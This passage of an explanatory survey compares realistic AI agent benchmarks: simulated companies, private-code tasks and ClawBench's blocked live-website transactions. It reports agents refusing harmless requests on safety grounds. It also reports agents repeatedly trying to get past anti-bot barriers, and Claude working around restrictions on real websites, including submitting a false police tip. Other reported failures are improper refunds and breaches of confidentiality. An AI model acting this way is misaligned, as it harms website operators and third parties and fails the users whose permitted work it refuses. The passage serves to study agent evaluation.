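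GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results, solving 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical matters and 61.3% of those that required discretion or fairness, such as keeping a confidence. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. The τ-bench agents that gave improper refunds to persistent customers had a similar weakness.

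These scores don't show that a person would do better. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. But the professionals were new to these simulated companies, while an employee usually knows the boss and the customers. The researchers also chose tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed, which lowers the agents' scores.

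*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) shows that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't always produce scores below 10%, at least for the best agents. The agent works through a nine-hour day with 15 simulated colleagues and succeeds only if it completes every duty and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

### A company that existed before the task

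Test writers usually choose the files that an agent receives. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this helps the agent. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from the records of a real one, changing all identifying details. Two experts then wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a change of supplier.

For each task, each expert also picked the files an agent would need. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the tasks with either one expert's selection or every file an employee in that position could open on that date. The experts picked a median of nine files. In the two positions that covered four of the tasks, the employee could open 775 files.

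| | Expert's selection | All the employee's files |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met once the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records opened per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents scored higher with the experts' files because they found the evidence more often. With all the files, they met 84.2% of the criteria when they had read the evidence and about 23% when they hadn't. If they had found the evidence 90.4% of the time, they would have met 0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23%, or about 78%, slightly more than they met with the experts' files. This calculation assumes the evidence they missed was no harder to use than the evidence they found.

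On one task, by contrast, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' files, although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that the agents needed to understand that evidence.

Having experts choose the files for agents can also hide differences between the agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files but by only 7.7 with the experts' selections, probably because Claude was better at searching. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the score on the same task by an average of 6.6 points, so a score depends partly on who built the test.

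The overall difference of 8.7 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6 points. All eight tasks come from one company, and nobody changed any files while the agents worked, whereas colleagues in a real office would.

### Private company code

*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes coding tasks based on private code licensed from other companies, so agents can't find the solutions online. In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The repaired service must also report an invalid address without stopping the invoice, and file the sale with the tax service once the invoice is settled. A repair that covered most of these rules would still produce wrong invoices.

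On tasks that use private code, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its runs in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% of its runs in Codex. The same models in the same scaffolds had solved 99.1% and 96.9% of the repaired tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The private code may explain only part of the drop, because the private-code tasks also involve several connected services and leave more for the agent to discover.

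There are only ten tasks, and each agent attempted each one eight times. The standard error of Claude Fable 5.1's score is between about 5 and 15 points, depending on how much its success rate varied between tasks. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, but even the larger error couldn't explain a drop from 99.1% to 38.8%.

### Buying and booking on real websites

A tester can't look inside Uber Eats or Booking.com to see whether an order exists, and doesn't want to place a real one. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops each transaction just before it takes effect. Its 153 everyday tasks, on 144 live platforms, include ordering food, booking travel and applying for jobs.

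1. A person completes the task in a recorded browser and identifies the message from the browser to the website that would place the order.
2. The agent attempts the same task on the real website, using a fictional customer's details.
3. When the agent presses the final button, software in the browser copies the message and blocks it, so the order never reaches the website.
4. A model judge compares the agent's order and the recording of its run with the person's, then passes or fails it.

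In one task from NAIL Group's *ClawBench*, the agent has 30 minutes to order one pad thai from Uber Eats for delivery to the customer's home, with the note "no peanuts". It passes if it reaches the last step of the checkout with exactly one pad thai, the right address and the note.

In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of eight models, 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. On travel tasks, the best score was 30.8%, or 4 of 13. All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks. Newer versions of the leading models have since come out, so these scores are probably too low for the agents of late 2026.

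The judge is also less reliable than its agreement rates suggest. A human reviewer agreed with it on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. But of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they didn't pass any of the same runs. GPT-5.4's success rate was low by either count, but it's unclear which of its runs succeeded.

Many failures had little to do with understanding the task. Websites blocked agents as suspected bots, partly because the agents typed unnaturally and didn't move the mouse as a person would. Some agents kept trying to get past these barriers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. Other agents refused harmless requests on safety grounds, and six of the eight models often stopped at the final confirmation step.

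In all these cases, the customer gets no dinner, so it makes sense to count them as failures of the service. They are weaker evidence that the agent is incompetent, because a website that blocks one agent may block a more capable one too. Stopping before payment could also be the right choice if the customer wants to check the order first, but ClawBench fails an agent that stops there.

TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard uses a newer set of 130 tasks and scores reaching the last step separately from getting the details right. A program first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of message, and a model judge then checks its contents. In May 2026, the best agent passed the first check on 48.5% of the tasks and both checks on 18.5%. On the 39 tasks that make up the difference, it submitted the right form, but the judge didn't accept what it had entered. The project's pages are inconsistent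 about whether the model was GLM-5.1 or openrouter-owl-alpha.

Online-Mind2Web, an earlier test, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Zhang and colleagues classify it as read-only, meaning the agent looks things up but doesn't place an order. Xue and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. They struggled with numerical and time limits, explored too little and relied too much on keyword searches.

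Kapoor and colleagues later measured a score of 42.3% for GPT-5, which cost $171 to run on the whole test. Claude Sonnet 4, in a different scaffold, scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. Princeton HAL's leaderboard for the test, *Online Mind2Web*, no longer adds new models, so it doesn't show how well current agents would do.

### Accidents on live systems

Blocking the last message doesn't make a live test completely safe. Zhang and colleagues checked the block on all 153 tasks with a person using the browser, and it worked every time. But an agent may take a different route and submit some other form on the way. The researchers don't promise that browsing will have no side effects, and they left out tasks that require several irreversible steps.

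In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work, including on some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

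That decision prevents more accidents like this during evaluations, but it also rules out tests such as ClawBench. The main types of test differ in how realistic, repeatable and safe they are.

| Where the agent acts | What is realistic | Can others repeat the test? | Harm outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated database, as in τ-bench | Company rules and a customer who replies | Yes | None |
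| Copies of websites, as in REAL | Pages and forms | Yes | None |
| Simulated company, as in CoworkerBench | Colleagues, deadlines and messages that take effect at once | Mostly | None |
| Live websites with the last message blocked, as in ClawBench | Current pages, prices and defences against bots | Not exactly, because websites change | Possible if the agent takes an unexpected route |
| Live systems with no block | Everything the agent meets | No | Possible at every step |

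A simulated company can include irreversible actions without harming anyone. In CoworkerBench, the agent can't take back an offer once the advertiser has seen it, but no real television station loses money. To make the runs comparable, Barres and colleagues advance the simulated clock by 30 seconds for each of the agent's turns and discard any run in which a scripted event didn't happen correctly. This control also limits the test, because the agent faces only the kinds of problems that the researchers thought of.

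Live tests can reveal problems that nobody planned, such as a new barrier against bots, but they are slow and expensive, which limits how often researchers can repeat each task. Zhang and colleagues publish recordings of their runs, so others can grade them again even after the websites have changed. It seems sensible to measure reliability in a simulation and use a smaller live test to find what the simulation omits.

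### From test scores to results in use

The most direct evidence would come from companies that used several agents with known test scores for real work and compared the results, such as the share of bookings that led to a complaint. None of these studies of simulated companies, private code or live websites did this. METR's merge study came closer because maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests. They said they would accept only about half, but nobody went on to use the patches.

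Comparing results across tests can still reveal differences that a single score might hide. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. On Real-SWE, Kimi K3 scored 18.8% and GPT-6 Astra 33.8%. In SWE-CoWork, Kimi K3 completed at most one assignment, while GPT-6 Astra completed eight. Neither comparison is precise, because Kimi K3 ran in different scaffolds on the first two tests and Real-SWE is small. But both suggest that agents with nearly equal scores on an easy test can perform very differently on harder work.

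This is reasonable evidence that agents will do worse when a job is less tidy than the test, but weak evidence of how much worse they will do in a particular workplace, because the drop varies so much between studies. Scores fell 8.7 points in WorkWorlds, where only the choice of files changed, and about 60 points between SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Real-SWE, which differ in nearly every respect.

General scores may also predict some qualities better than others. Barres and colleagues compared their results with Epoch's Capabilities Index, a broad measure of a model's general ability. The index had a correlation of 0.30 with how often models kept information confidential and 0.87 with how they did on all the other checks, so it accounts for 9% of the variation in the first and 76% in the second. With only eleven models, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. An employer can probably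 use a model's general scores to guess whether it will get routine office work done, but would have to test separately whether it can keep information confidential.
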